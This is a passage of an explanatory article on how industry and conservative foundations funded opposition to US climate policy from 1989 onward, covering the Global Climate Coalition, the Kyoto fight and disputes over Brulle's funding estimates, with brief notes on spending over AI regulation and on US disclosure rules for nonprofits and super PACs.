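# Industry and foundation money against climate policy and against AI regulation

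## Countermovements, political money and what the law makes public

Private money has funded organised opposition to climate policy in the United States since 1989, and to the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. Companies, trade associations and conservative foundations financed coalitions and think tanks that fought legal limits on carbon emissions, while other foundations financed climate expertise and advocacy. Technology companies and investors have spent heavily against laws on the safety of advanced AI systems, and a rival network, whose funders include the AI company Anthropic, has spent heavily for them. Social scientists have had decades to study the campaign against climate policy but still dispute how much it changed. The campaign against AI regulation is still under way, and many of the filings that would help show who paid for it are not yet due.

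### What a countermovement is

A countermovement is an organised effort to stop the changes that a social movement seeks. The climate countermovement is the American network of companies, trade associations, think tanks, advocacy groups and funders that opposes mandatory limits on carbon emissions. The sociologist Robert Brulle, who has spent years measuring it, explains in *Denialism* (2020) why such a countermovement would form.

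His account starts with what sociologists call a field frame, the shared sense among people who work in a policy field of which practices are proper. Incumbents do well under the existing frame and want to keep it, while challengers want to replace it. In climate policy, the old frame was to ignore carbon emissions in everyday practice. In 1960, hardly anyone outside a few laboratories expected a power company to justify the carbon dioxide it released by burning coal.

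An incumbent in that position has little reason to pay for a public defence, which would draw attention to the practice. It may belong to a trade association that looks after the industry's common business, and that is usually enough. But this changes once the challengers begin to win. Brulle draws here on the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, who argued in 1996 that countermovements originate when a movement starts to influence public policy and so threatens established interests. The leaders of those interests then supply money and organisation, and they recruit people whose livelihoods or convictions already incline them to the same side.

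The climate chronology fits fairly well. According to Brulle, the fossil fuel industry became increasingly aware of global warming from 1958 on, and by the mid-1980s companies and their associations had built up extensive expertise. Yet the campaign to discredit climate science began in earnest only in 1989, a year after the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that warming was under way and made it a political issue. An older movement in the American West followed the same order. Congress passed laws protecting federal land and wildlife in the 1960s and 1970s, and ranchers and miners rebelled against them between 1979 and 1983. Their successor, the Wise Use movement, grew from an estimated 200 member groups in 1988 to more than 1,500 in 1995. Many of those groups later opposed climate action.

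The lead industry fits this pattern less well. In 1918 it began a 35-year campaign to persuade the public that lead was safe, but at that point it faced medical research and hardly a movement that had already won victories. So countermovements tend to follow a movement's victories but don't always, and a threat to sales can prompt one as well as a threat from legislators can.

Opponents may have political motives as well as financial ones. Brulle describes the climate countermovement as a loose assembly of groups with two origins, companies defending their business and conservatives who saw climate policy as a licence for government to intervene throughout the economy. A foundation with no stake in coal could give for the second reason alone. The word "countermovement" leaves open whether the opponents are right or honest, but it assumes that one can tell incumbents from challengers. That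 is easy enough with coal but harder with AI, because the leading companies are often young and one of them helps to pay for the campaign to regulate AI.

A countermovement does broader work than ordinary lobbying. Besides seeking votes on bills, it tries to preserve what the public takes for granted, which requires books, experts, advertisements and many years. It therefore needs several kinds of organisation, which American law treats very differently.

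### The legal vehicles

Most think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Anyone, including a company, can donate to one and usually deduct the gift from taxable income. In exchange, the charity must stay out of election campaigns and can do only limited lobbying, though it can publish as much research as it likes on a pending bill. Each year it files Form 990, a public return that covers its income, spending, senior salaries and grants to other organisations.

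The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) require a charity to report to the federal tax agency each person or organization that gave it $5,000 or more in the year. The public copy omits donors' names and addresses but keeps the amounts. A charity with broad public support can report only donors who gave more than 2% of the year's contributions, where that exceeds $5,000. If it received $700,000 in contributions, the threshold is $14,000.

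By contrast, the public can see both who gives to private foundations, the charities through which a single family or company typically gives, and which organisations those foundations fund. This is a large part of why research on climate money has so often focused on foundations. For other exempt groups, the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* explains that contributors named in the original application for tax exemption are not protected from disclosure, so a new organisation's first backers may appear there.

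These records become public late. According to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, an organisation whose accounts follow the calendar year must file by 15 May of the next year, and gets six more months if it asks. A gift made in January 2026 may therefore stay out of the public record until mid-November 2027, about 22 months later. IRS rules also require an organisation to show its returns for only three years, so a historian of the 1990s has to rely on copies kept by others.

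An advocacy group is usually a 501(c)(4), which the tax code calls a social welfare organisation. Anyone may donate, but donors get no charitable deduction. The group may lobby without limit for its purpose, and it may campaign for or against candidates as long as campaigning is not its main activity. It files the same Form 990 on the same timetable, again without donors' names. Until 2020 it also had to give the tax agency the names of its larger donors in confidence. Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) reported that new regulations had ended that duty for advocacy groups and trade associations. They must still keep the names and produce them if the agency audits them.

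Trade associations come under section 501(c)(6). Member companies pay dues, and the association acts for the industry as a whole. It may lobby without limit and campaign within much the same bounds as an advocacy group. It also files Form 990, equally late and without naming contributors. Many associations publicize their members because a long list impresses legislators, but outsiders generally cannot find out how much each member paid or for which campaign.

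A donor-advised fund is, strictly, an account inside a charity, though people often use the term for the charity too. The Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds* gives the statutory test. The account must be identifiable by the donor's contributions, the sponsoring charity must own and control it, and the donor must expect to advise on how the charity invests or distributes the money. According to the IRS, the charity takes legal control when it receives the gift, and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising. In practice, sponsors tend to follow the advice. Anyone may open an account, and the money goes mostly to other charities, including think tanks. The sponsor's annual return, which appears as late as any other charity's, lists the organisations that received grants but not which donors suggested them. The best-known example in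 climate politics is Donors Trust, a sponsor that many conservative givers use.

Election law governs super PACs, political committees that date from court decisions in 2010. They may accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other organisations, but not from foreign nationals or federal contractors. They may spend without limit for or against candidates, but may not give to a candidate's campaign or coordinate that spending with it. Leading the Future, a network that technology investors and executives fund to promote light federal AI rules, works through super PACs.

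A super PAC must report to the Federal Election Commission the name, address, occupation and employer of each individual who gives it more than $200 in a year. It files these reports monthly or quarterly in an election year, but may file only twice in other years. It must report its larger outlays on a race, called independent expenditures, within 48 hours, or within 24 hours shortly before the vote. Donors can avoid being disclosed before a general election by giving in the final weeks, because those gifts appear only in a report filed a month after the election. If donors instead give to an advocacy group that funds the super PAC, the public usually sees only the group's name. This is one of the main forms of undisclosed money, or "dark money", which is political or advocacy spending whose original source appears in no public record.

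Registered lobbyists, finally, receive fees or a salary, not donations. Companies, associations, advocacy groups and, within legal limits, charities may all employ them. Federal lobbying reports are due 20 days after each quarter ends. They list the client, the subjects and bills, the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, and the total amount, rounded to the nearest $10,000. They do not show which side the client took or divide the total by subject, so a technology company's figure may cover taxes, immigration and AI together. States keep their own registers of lobbyists and election spending, and their rules vary considerably.

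### One gift by three routes

Suppose that an investor has $1 million to spend against some regulation and parts with it on 10 March 2026.

She might give the $1 million directly to a think tank that raises $8 million that year. The gift is well above 2% of the total, so the think tank reports it to the tax agency under her name. By November 2027 at the latest, a researcher can read the public copy of the return, which lists the $1,000,000 contribution but leaves out her name. The researcher can't learn who gave the money unless she or the think tank discloses it. If she had given through her family's private foundation, the foundation's own return would list the think tank and the amount, and the researcher could trace the gift from the foundation to the think tank.

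She might instead pay the million into a donor-advised fund and wait until 2027 before advising a grant to the same think tank. A researcher will find that grant in the sponsor's return for 2027, which may not appear until November 2028, 32 months after she gave the money away. The return shows that the sponsor paid the think tank, but no public record connects the investor with either. If the sponsor has the broad support that brings it under the 2% rule and takes in more than $50 million a year, her gift falls below the threshold, and the sponsor does not have to name her on Schedule B, even to the tax agency. If she gave through the family foundation, the researcher would see $1 million go from the foundation to the sponsor and $1 million go from the sponsor to the think tank, but would have no way to match the two among perhaps hundreds of other payments in and out. Adding up both payments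 would also count the money twice.

If she gives to a super PAC instead, her name, her employer, the date and the amount are on a public website by 20 April 2026. As the committee buys advertisements, the researcher can see which candidates it supports or attacks and how much it spends, often within two days. But her million has been pooled with other donors' money, so nobody can tell which advertisement it bought.

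The same sum from the same donor thus becomes public within six weeks or stays anonymous permanently, depending on how it is given. Election money looks large partly because it is disclosed. The Climate Social Science Network's *Obstructing action* (2021) reports that 74% of contributions to climate countermovement groups between 2003 and 2018 came from unidentified sources, so any ranking of those groups' funders covers only those who can be identified.

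### Cap and trade, AI safety laws and preemption

Most of the money in both histories went into fights over a few kinds of law. One is cap and trade, which sets a legal limit on total emissions and divides it into permits that companies can buy and sell. Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tons, and the cap for both together is 160. The first can cut emissions for $10 a ton and the second for $50. If each had to cut 20 tons, the total cost would be $1,200. With trading, the first plant cuts 40 tons for $400 and sells its 20 spare permits to the second for between $10 and $50 each, and total emissions are the same. The government may auction the permits or give some away. Free permits are worth money, so even companies that accept the cap have a lot to gain by lobbying for them.

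An AI safety law requires developers of the most capable AI models to assess, disclose or reduce the risk of serious harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It might require them to publish a safety plan or report dangerous incidents. Whether a developer is covered often depends on the computing power used to train its model or on the company's size. Laws on faked images or biased hiring software also regulate AI, but they address other problems.

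Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further, or it can set a uniform rule and forbid them from doing so. Companies that operate nationwide benefit from having one rule instead of fifty. Disputes are usually over what that rule contains, because a federal law that blocks state rules and adds few of its own amounts to deregulation.

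### Who paid, what it bought, and whether it mattered

People who write about political money often conflate who paid with what the money was for. Donors can be identified only as far as disclosure rules allow. Even a complete list of donors would leave some doubt about purpose, because a think tank that works on taxes, schools and climate reports its contributions as a single total, and many donors give to organisations that already agreed with them.

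Tracing what the money produced requires different evidence, such as publications, advertisements, testimony and meetings with legislators. Brulle cites other scholars' finding that conservative think tanks were involved in 92% of the books sceptical of climate science published between 1972 and 2005. That figure measures output, not its effect on readers' opinions or senators' votes.

Whether the money changed the outcome is much the hardest of the three questions to answer. Brulle concludes that the opposition has influenced both public perceptions and political action on climate change, though he also allows that American inaction has several explanations. Showing such an effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without the spending. A defeat that follows spending is not enough evidence, because donors choose where to spend. They may put money into a contest because it is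 close, or back a side that was going to win anyway, and in either case the spending and the result would appear together even if the money had no effect. A researcher needs a comparison, such as similar legislators of whom only some faced the spending, or a similar bill that nobody paid to stop.

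## The industry coalition and the think tanks against the Kyoto treaty, 1989 to 2001

The Global Climate Coalition, which lasted from 1989 to 2001, was the first and largest American industry group formed to fight limits on carbon emissions. Its main target became the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that required rich countries to cut their emissions. In *Advocating inaction*, Brulle (2022) reconstructed the coalition's history from tax filings, the archives of its parent association, 18 appearances before Congress, 842 press items and four interview transcripts. Several of the internal papers he found are now publicly available through ClimateFiles' *2022 Brulle paper references*.

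### A committee of manufacturers

In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers, an American trade association, started the coalition as a project of its air quality task force. Sixteen organisations met once a month. They were worried about James Hansen's testimony of the previous summer, which they thought alarmist, and about the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which had just obliged chemical companies to phase out substances that damage the ozone layer. They wanted to prevent similar rules for carbon dioxide.

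The coalition listed 43 members by July 1989 and peaked at 79 in June 1991. Membership then varied between 45 and 70. On average, electric utilities made up about 22% of members. Coal and steel companies, and the railways that hauled the coal, together made up about the same share. Oil and gas companies averaged only 15%, but that figure understates the oil industry's part, because its trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, belonged from the start and represented all the major companies. A count of members also gives small and large firms the same weight, and Brulle could not establish who controlled the coalition.

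The coalition separated from its parent, the manufacturers' association, in October 1991 because only recognised non-profit organisations could take part in the United Nations conference on environment and development, due in Rio de Janeiro the next year. The association continued to fund it, and there are no separate accounts before 1994. From then on, members' dues provided all its income. In 1994 a company paid between $2,500 and $10,000. Spending rose from about $550,000 that year to more than $2 million in 1997, then fell back to about $550,000 in 2001. The recorded total is $8.3 million, or roughly $1 million a year.

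### Three arguments and four kinds of work

The coalition was testifying in Congress a month after its founding. By September 1990 it had settled on three arguments: that the science was too uncertain to act on, that mandatory cuts would hurt the economy, and that any agreement had to bind developing countries as well as rich ones. The case was hard to defeat because each argument could stand without the others. A senator who accepted the science could still vote against a treaty because of petrol prices, or because China had no obligations under it.

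Brulle told The Intercept, for *Documents Show How Polluting Industries Mobilized to Block Climate Action*, that the coalition's publicists treated doubt about the science as one talking point among several, not the central one. He thinks people are mistaken when they remember the coalition mainly for that argument. The coalition's communications plan for 1994 and 1995 supports his view. In it, the public relations consultant E. Bruce Harrison expected economic consequences to attract more attention than scientific uncertainty, especially if "people on Main Street" could see what they stood to lose.

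Brulle sorts the coalition's work into four activities, of which contesting the science is the best known. In December 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. That month the coalition's own scientists gave it an internal memorandum that rejected nearly all the contrarians' arguments. The coalition still continued to contest the science, and it joined a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the IPCC's conclusion. At an IPCC presentation, in newspaper advertisements and in an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal*, critics accused Santer of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons and of evading peer review. The IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, publicly explained what Santer had done. In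 July 1996 the governments negotiating on climate endorsed the report, and one IPCC official called the attack "totally ineffective".

In June 1998 the coalition circulated a study it had commissioned from the forecasting firm WEFA, which put the direct cost of the Kyoto treaty to a family of four at $2,700. That August a trade newspaper used another coalition-sponsored study to warn of losses of up to $120 billion, while the White House estimated between $7 billion and $12 billion. Paul Bernstein, an economist who wrote several of the coalition's studies, later said that they intentionally left out a full examination of the cost of doing nothing. If a policy costs $100 and prevents $80 of damage, its net cost is $20, but a study that leaves out the damage will report $100. The historian Ben Franta, whose research The Intercept described, found that the same few economists worked for the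 coalition, the American Petroleum Institute and various conservative think tanks. He argues that their results became conventional wisdom while the attacks on the science lost force.

The coalition relied for public relations on Harrison, who had earlier developed the chemical industry's attack on Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. In July 1995 his firm proposed to concentrate on particular congressional districts, recruit business leaders there to speak for the coalition, and get them into the local press. It also planned to find an outside economist to make the coalition's case to journalists. Members of Congress would then hear the argument from employers in their districts and read it in newspapers, from people who appeared to be independent.

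The clearest case of the coalition's lobbying dates from 1993. The climate convention agreed the year before required each government to publish a plan for its emissions, and the new Clinton administration had to choose between mandatory limits and voluntary measures. The coalition lobbied for voluntary measures and put its case to Congress twice that March. In October the administration released a plan that relied entirely on voluntary measures. The coalition then told the manufacturers' association that it had "played a pivotal role". The association was its sponsor, so the coalition had good reason to claim credit, and Brulle gives no account from inside the administration to check the claim against.

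### From Rio to Kyoto

Negotiations on that convention had begun in February 1991. The coalition argued throughout for voluntary action and new technology. Just before the IPCC presented its 1992 findings, the coalition held a press conference at which two critics of climate science, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer, said there was essentially no evidence for global warming. At Rio it handed out a video, *The Greening of Planet Earth*, which claimed that more carbon dioxide would increase harvests and feed the hungry. The coalition also insisted that developing countries cut emissions at the same time as rich ones. Brulle reads this demand as a deliberate obstacle, since developing countries were never going to agree.

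The finished convention contained no binding cuts. The coalition urged the Senate to approve it, and the Senate did so by voice vote in October 1992. But American negotiators had also demanded a text without binding cuts, so the result does not show how much influence the coalition had.

The coalition sent a delegation of 25 people to the first annual conference of the convention's members, in Berlin in April 1995, but failed to stop governments from agreeing to negotiate numerical limits with deadlines. In 1996 the Clinton administration backed mandatory cuts, and the coalition turned to the Senate, which has to approve any treaty by a two-thirds majority. William O'Keefe, who led the coalition, recalled weekly meetings with members of Congress. The coalition worked with Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, to build support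 for a resolution on the coming treaty. O'Keefe testified before a Senate committee on 17 July 1997.

Eight days later the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0, telling the administration that it would not ratify a treaty that required the United States to cut emissions without binding developing countries too, or one that would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate had now officially adopted two of the coalition's three arguments as conditions, but not the third, about uncertain science.

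In September the coalition and several trade associations formed a separate body, the Global Climate Information Project, which launched a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work." Brulle told The Intercept that the campaigners had taken a world map and cut out every country that did not have to comply.

Governments nevertheless adopted the treaty at Kyoto that December. It required rich countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2012, with a 7% cut for the United States. Developing countries had no such duty, so the treaty failed the Senate's first condition. The Clinton administration signed it in November 1998 and, at a conference in Buenos Aires the same month, tried and failed to draw developing countries in through cap and trade. The administration never sent the treaty to the Senate, and President George W. Bush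 withdrew from it in March 2001.

### Why the members left

By then the coalition had lost most of its best-known members. Brulle dates BP's departure to October 1996, shortly after the failed attack on Santer, while McCright and Dunlap (2003), in *Defeating Kyoto*, date it to 1997, the same year as DuPont's. Shell left in 1998, Ford in 1999, and DaimlerChrysler, General Motors and Texaco in 2000.

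Some companies left under pressure. Shareholders put forward critical resolutions, the campaign group Ozone Action targeted members, and protesters turned up at Shell's annual meeting in 1997. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap also suggest a commercial motive, since multinational companies had customers in Europe who expected greener conduct. Others saw no more need for the coalition. A former official told Brulle that many American firms expected the treaty never to be ratified and "turned their attention elsewhere". On this last explanation, companies stopped paying because they had already won, rather than because campaigners and customers had made opposition damaging to them.

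In March 2000 the coalition reorganised so that only trade associations could belong. This spared companies the embarrassment of membership, but they could still support the coalition indirectly. An oil company that had resigned, for example, could still pay dues to the American Petroleum Institute. The coalition stopped work in the summer of 2001 and announced its end in January 2002.

### The conservative think tanks

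The think tanks had less reason to give up, because their objection was political and a shift in European consumer taste did not alter it. McCright and Dunlap observed in 2003 that the think tanks' position had barely changed since Kyoto, while much of business had moved. Later research supports them. *The science for climate change only feeds the denial*, in The Conversation, reports that researchers found denial of the science taking up a growing share of conservative think tanks' output since about 2009, though they had expected the think tanks to move on to debating policy.

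*Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (McCright and Dunlap, 2000) examines what conservative think tanks argued about global warming before Kyoto. The two sociologists combined five existing lists of influential conservative think tanks and added three groups that specialised in the environment, for a total of 30 organisations. Of these, 26 had websites, and 14 had posted something on global warming dated between 1990 and 1997. The sociologists found 278 documents and obtained 224. They read 50 to identify recurring themes, then sorted all 224 by theme, counting a document under each theme it contained.

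Of the 224 documents, 159 (71%) attacked the evidence for global warming, most by calling it uncertain. The claim that policies against warming would do more harm than good appeared in 139 (62%), nearly always on the grounds that they would damage the American economy. Only 30 (13%) argued that a warmer world would be better, for instance because of lower heating bills or less disease. The think tanks shared the coalition's first two arguments but put much less emphasis on foreign countries. The study's closest category, a threat to national sovereignty, applied to only nine documents.

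The think tanks published more as the Kyoto conference approached. McCright and Dunlap found 27 documents from the years up to 1995 and 197 from 1996 and 1997, including 166 from 1997 alone. Books and long policy studies made up 85% of the earlier group but only 21% of the later one, in which press releases and newspaper opinion pieces were the most common types. The conference is a sensible explanation for the increase, but the method probably exaggerates it, because many organisations built their first websites in the mid-1990s and a press release from 1991 was less likely to end up on one than a press release from 1997. The tally also counts a one-page release the same as a book.

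In *Defeating Kyoto*, McCright and Dunlap examined what access this work had gained. They followed five scientists who publicly rejected the mainstream view, Sallie Baliunas, Robert Balling, Richard Lindzen, Michaels and Singer. All but Balling held a position at one or more of the think tanks. The five wrote 20 of the 224 documents, and 62 of the other 204 cited at least one of them as an expert. McCright and Dunlap then identified 37 congressional hearings between 1990 and 1997 that dealt mainly with global warming and classified the 287 testimonies.

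Their main explanation is the election of November 1994, when Republicans won both houses of Congress and gained the power to call hearings and choose most of the witnesses. In 1993, industry representatives, think-tank fellows and the five sceptics together gave less than 10% of the testimony. By 1997, they gave 14 of the 26 testimonies, or 54%. From 1995 on, the sceptics appeared about as often as all the other natural scientists combined, not counting those who spoke for an agency or an interest group.

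The five sceptics testified seven times in the five years before the new Congress sat and six times in the three years after, an increase from 1.4 to 2 appearances a year. Testimonies by other scientists fell from 34 in 1992 to one in 1997, the year of Kyoto, when the sceptics also gave one. The new Congress therefore changed the hearings much more by replacing scientists with industry witnesses than by promoting sceptics.

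Newspaper coverage changed in a similar way. In seven large American papers, five eminent climate scientists appeared as sources in 33 articles in 1990, while the sceptics appeared in ten. By 1996 and 1997 the two groups were about level. McCright and Dunlap blame the journalistic habit of quoting one expert from each side, which gives a small minority half the space. They conclude that the think tanks played a decisive role in the treaty's defeat. However, their data measure whose views were heard and do not show whether any senator changed his or her mind.

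The 92% figure for sceptical books that Brulle cites comes from a 2008 study by Peter Jacques, Dunlap and Mark Freeman. They collected 141 English-language books from 1972 to 2005 that denied or played down environmental problems of any kind, including pesticides and the ozone layer as well as climate. They counted a book as linked to a conservative think tank if its author was affiliated with one or a think tank had published it. They found links for 130 books, 62 through the author alone, five through the publisher alone and 63 through both. Six of the 141 books appeared in the 1970s and 14 in the 1980s, while 81% appeared in or after 1992, the year of the Rio conference. The researchers also checked 50 think tanks with an interest in the environment and found sceptical material on the websites of 45.

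These figures make it hard to describe the sceptical authors as scattered independents, but they do not establish that think tanks produced the scepticism. A conservative think tank would be likely to recruit someone who had already written a sceptical book, and the study would count that book as linked. The study also did not measure what share of books on the other side came from authors with ties to environmental groups, which would be a useful comparison. The think tanks' funding is a separate matter, and good records of it begin only in 2003.

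### A small budget and a unanimous vote

Brulle told the magazine Grist that the coalition's campaign had "achieved enormous success", and the magazine added that it had done so on a budget of between $500,000 and $2 million a year. In his article, he more cautiously calls the coalition one of several organisations that worked successfully to stop climate action. The stronger claim is the one that gets repeated, but there are problems with both the budget figure and the claimed effect.

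The coalition's recorded budget understates what industry spent against climate policy. It leaves out the years before 1994, when the manufacturers' association was paying the coalition's costs, and whatever members spent on their own lobbyists. It also leaves out most of the $13 million advertising campaign, which cost more than the coalition recorded spending in eight years. The coalition spent only about $2 million in total in 1997, so at most that much of the campaign's cost can have gone through its books.

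The advertising was the most expensive part of the campaign, but it began in September 1997, too late to affect the most important vote, the Senate's Byrd-Hagel vote in July. O'Keefe thought the advertisements had turned the public against Kyoto, but McCright and Dunlap cite polls from 1998 in which a strong majority of Americans wanted the Senate to ratify the treaty. After Kyoto, the coalition and its partners tried to raise money for another round of advertising, but the members declined because they thought the Byrd-Hagel vote and the Republican majority were protection enough.

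The margin also makes it difficult to believe that a lobby with a seven-figure budget was what kept the treaty from winning Senate approval. If all 100 senators had voted on the treaty, its supporters would have needed 67. Even with the five who missed the July vote, they would have had to win over 62 of the 95 who had just endorsed conditions that Kyoto failed to meet. A unanimous vote is a poor measure of hostility, however. The resolution left room for a treaty that did bind developing countries, so a senator who wanted action on climate could still vote for it. And because no senator dissented, researchers cannot compare the coalition's dealings with supporters and opponents of the resolution.

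Senators had many other reasons to oppose the treaty. It restricted American factories and exempted Chinese ones, which made it hard to defend in a manufacturing state, and labour unions as well as companies opposed it. McCright and Dunlap add that warming was slow and its worst effects lay in the future, while the costs of acting would come early. They also write that environmental groups seldom made warming their highest priority, and that Democrats gave climate bills only modest support even when they controlled Congress before 1994. Brulle adds that the Lewinsky scandal left Clinton with little political capital to push for a treaty in 1998.

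The coalition took much the same arguments to Berlin, Geneva and Kyoto, and governments overrode it each time. It succeeded in Washington, where legislators already had coal mines, car plants and an election system to consider. This rough comparison suggests that the audience accounted for a good deal of the result.

The strongest argument for Brulle's view comes from the years before the vote. The coalition had demanded duties for developing countries since 1990, when few senators had thought about the subject, and seven years later that demand was the first condition in the Senate's resolution. A lobby can influence legislators by giving them a respectable reason to do what they are already inclined to do, and testifying costs little. The coalition may well have affected how the resolution was worded and how readily both parties supported it. But even the evidence for this comes largely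 from people with an interest in claiming credit. Brulle interviewed officials of the coalition and the IPCC but no senators, and the most favorable account of the coalition's achievements is promotional material from Harrison's firm, which Brulle calls a "brag sheet".

In June 2001 State Department staff prepared talking points for a meeting with the coalition, including the line that the president had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". This is weak evidence that the coalition changed his position, because officials write such lines before meeting a friendly delegation, and Bush had already been a staunch critic of the treaty as a candidate, as the Center for Public Integrity reported. During the campaign he had also promised to seek the first legal limits on carbon dioxide from American power plants, but he dropped that promise within two months of taking office. If outside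 pressure moved him on climate, it more likely did so on power plants than on the treaty.

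## Who paid for the climate-sceptical think tanks, 2003 to 2018

Members' dues funded the Global Climate Coalition, so its membership list showed roughly who was paying. The think tanks that outlasted it rely mainly on gifts, and the donors can stay anonymous. Brulle made the first thorough attempt to trace those gifts in *Institutionalizing delay* (2014), which covers 2003 to 2010. The paper is also the source of the best-known number in the dispute, $900 million a year, which many newspapers misreported.

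### Brulle's first count

Brulle started from a list of 118 American think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that he judged to be part of the climate countermovement. He found income figures for 91 of them in federal tax records. He then used those records and grant data from the Foundation Center to look for foundations that had funded these groups. He found 5,299 grants from 140 foundations, worth $558 million in all, according to *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, the press release that his employer, Drexel University, issued with the study.

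He also treated the grants as a network. Each foundation and each recipient is a point, and a line joins two points if money passed between them. One can then rank foundations by degree, the number of lines each has. A foundation that gave $10,000 to each of 30 groups has a degree of 30, while one that gave $5 million to a single think tank has a degree of 1, so the ranking favours donors who supported many groups, regardless of how much they gave. It can't show that those donors acted together, because conservative foundations looking for conservative groups to support will tend to choose the same few dozen anyway.

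Four groups of donors gave 31% of the $558 million. Donors Trust and its sister organisation Donors Capital Fund gave almost $79 million over the eight years, according to Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate*. Foundations partly associated with Richard Scaife, an heir to the Mellon fortune, gave $39.6 million, and the Bradley Foundation of Milwaukee gave $29.6 million. Foundations affiliated with the Koch brothers or their oil, gas and petrochemical company, Koch Industries, gave $26.3 million. The Drexel release describes the leading conservative foundations as promoters of free-market ideas in many fields, so their support for a think tank may have had little to do with climate.

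### Donors Trust and ExxonMobil

Donors Trust and Donors Capital supplied 3.3% of the foundation money that Brulle could identify in 2003 and 23.7% in 2010. Over the same years, the share from the ExxonMobil Foundation, the oil company's charitable arm, fell from 4.7% to zero. The Drexel release noted that giving through an untraceable channel had risen as Exxon and the Kochs pulled back from visible giving. The oil money may have moved into that channel, but these trends alone don't show that it did.

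Some of Exxon's money may have moved to Donors Trust, but that could explain less than a quarter of the rise in the two donor-advised funds' share. The funds gained 20.4 percentage points, while Exxon's foundation lost 4.7. A spokesman for Exxon told Scientific American that in the mid-2000s the company had stopped funding several think tanks because their position on climate change could distract from the discussion about energy. That would explain the foundation's decline without any hidden transfer. But the spokesman's account covers only several think tanks, and the foundation's returns do not show what the company itself gives to a think tank or pays to a trade association.

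The release also says that the Koch foundations made no publicly traceable contributions after 2007. This is hard to reconcile with Brulle's later work, which still ranks them among the dominant donors for 2003 to 2018.

Donors Trust conceals its donors but not its recipients, so outsiders could add up where its money went. Greenpeace counted at least $146 million to more than 100 groups in about a decade, as Democracy Now!'s *The ATM for Climate Denial* reported. This was over a third of everything Donors Trust gave. The Guardian's count, quoted in Physics Today's *Columbia Journalism Review affirms coverage of secretive climate denial funding network*, was $118 million to 102 groups. Brulle's count was the lowest of the three. The counts presumably differ because each used its own list and years.

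All three count whole grants, whatever the money was for. Whitney Ball, who ran Donors Trust, told Scientific American that one large annual grant to the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, had nothing to do with global warming. She conceded that she had not read Brulle's study, though she thought him more systematic and honest than earlier researchers. She said many of her account holders were individuals from the business world who had good reasons to stay anonymous. Outsiders cannot check how many of them made their money in oil. Brulle's figures still show that donors using an anonymous channel supplied a fast-growing part of the foundation money. By 2010, a researcher who looked only at foundations giving under their own names would have missed nearly a quarter of it.

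### What the $900 million was

The 91 organisations took in $7.2 billion between 2003 and 2010, an average of $900 million a year. The total covers money from any source and for any purpose, including gifts, members' dues and investment income.

Trade associations received about 71% of this money. The United States Chamber of Commerce, a typical large entry, took in $199 million in 2010 and lobbies on nearly everything that affects business. The remaining $260 million or so a year went to all the think tanks and advocacy groups together, most of which also worked on taxes, schools, health care or foreign policy.

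The oddest entry on Brulle's list is the Intermountain Rural Electric Association, a customer-owned electricity company in Colorado. Capital Research Center's *Climate Dollars* (2017), the most detailed attack on Brulle's study, found that it took in $246.5 million in 2010, about a fifth of the $1.2 billion that Brulle counted for the year. Its main contribution to climate scepticism seems to have been $100,000 in 2006, or 0.05% of its revenue that year, to support the work of Patrick Michaels, one of the five scientists Republicans had often called before Congress. Brulle had some reason to include the company, since it also opposed measures that would raise the price of electricity. But counting its customers' electricity bills makes his total nearly useless as a measure of campaigning.

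Brulle acknowledged in the study that he was counting total income, and the Drexel release noted that not all of it went to climate work. Scientific American repeated the warning, but other outlets left it out. A Guardian headline, as quoted by Capital Research Center, said that conservative groups "spend $1bn a year to fight action on climate change". The Guardian later changed this to "up to $1bn", which still treated the groups' total income as spending on climate work. In 2015 the medical journal The Lancet repeated the figure of about $900 million a year as the countermovement's funding. CNN said that foundations had "bankrolled denial" with their $558 million in grants. The Philadelphia Inquirer gave the eight-year total as $7.2 million, a thousandth of the real figure.

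The university helped cause the confusion. In its release, it said that conservative foundations had "bank-rolled denial" and that about 75% of the organisations' income came from unidentifiable sources. The 75% figure fits only if the trade associations are excluded. The foundation grants that Brulle identified averaged about $70 million a year, which is about a quarter of the remaining $260 million. Those grants are only 8% of the full $900 million, which would leave 92% unidentified. Readers of the release had no way of knowing that the two headline numbers described different sets of organisations.

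Capital Research Center disclosed its interest in the matter. It was on Brulle's list and had received money from Exxon and from Koch foundations. Its strongest point is that Brulle knew the weakness of his method. In 2011 he had objected when the academic Matthew Nisbet compared the whole budgets of groups on the two sides, because environmental groups spend much of theirs on buying land and maintaining trails. If that objection is valid, it also applies to electricity companies.

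The centre then made its own estimate for 2010, using tax filings, websites, annual reports and press mentions, and asking the organisations where it could. It concluded that at most 5 or 6% of the groups' spending went on engaging the public about the science of warming. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, about three of the 70 leading experts worked mainly on the subject. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, listed five climate experts on a staff of nearly 300, and four of them also covered other subjects. A spokesperson for the Landmark Legal Foundation said it did no climate work.

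The centre admits that its estimate is rough, and some of it rests on what the groups said about themselves. Its claim that Brulle overstated the sum by 93% is based on revenue of $1.51 billion for 2010, which is the centre's own count, not Brulle's. The estimate also covers only work on climate science. It would exclude a study arguing that a carbon tax would ruin Ohio's economy, although such economic arguments had probably served the Global Climate Coalition better than its attacks on the science. Even so, 5 or 6% of the $1.34 billion that the groups spent is between $67 million and $80 million in a single year, which is still a fairly large sum.

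### From $616 million to $36 million

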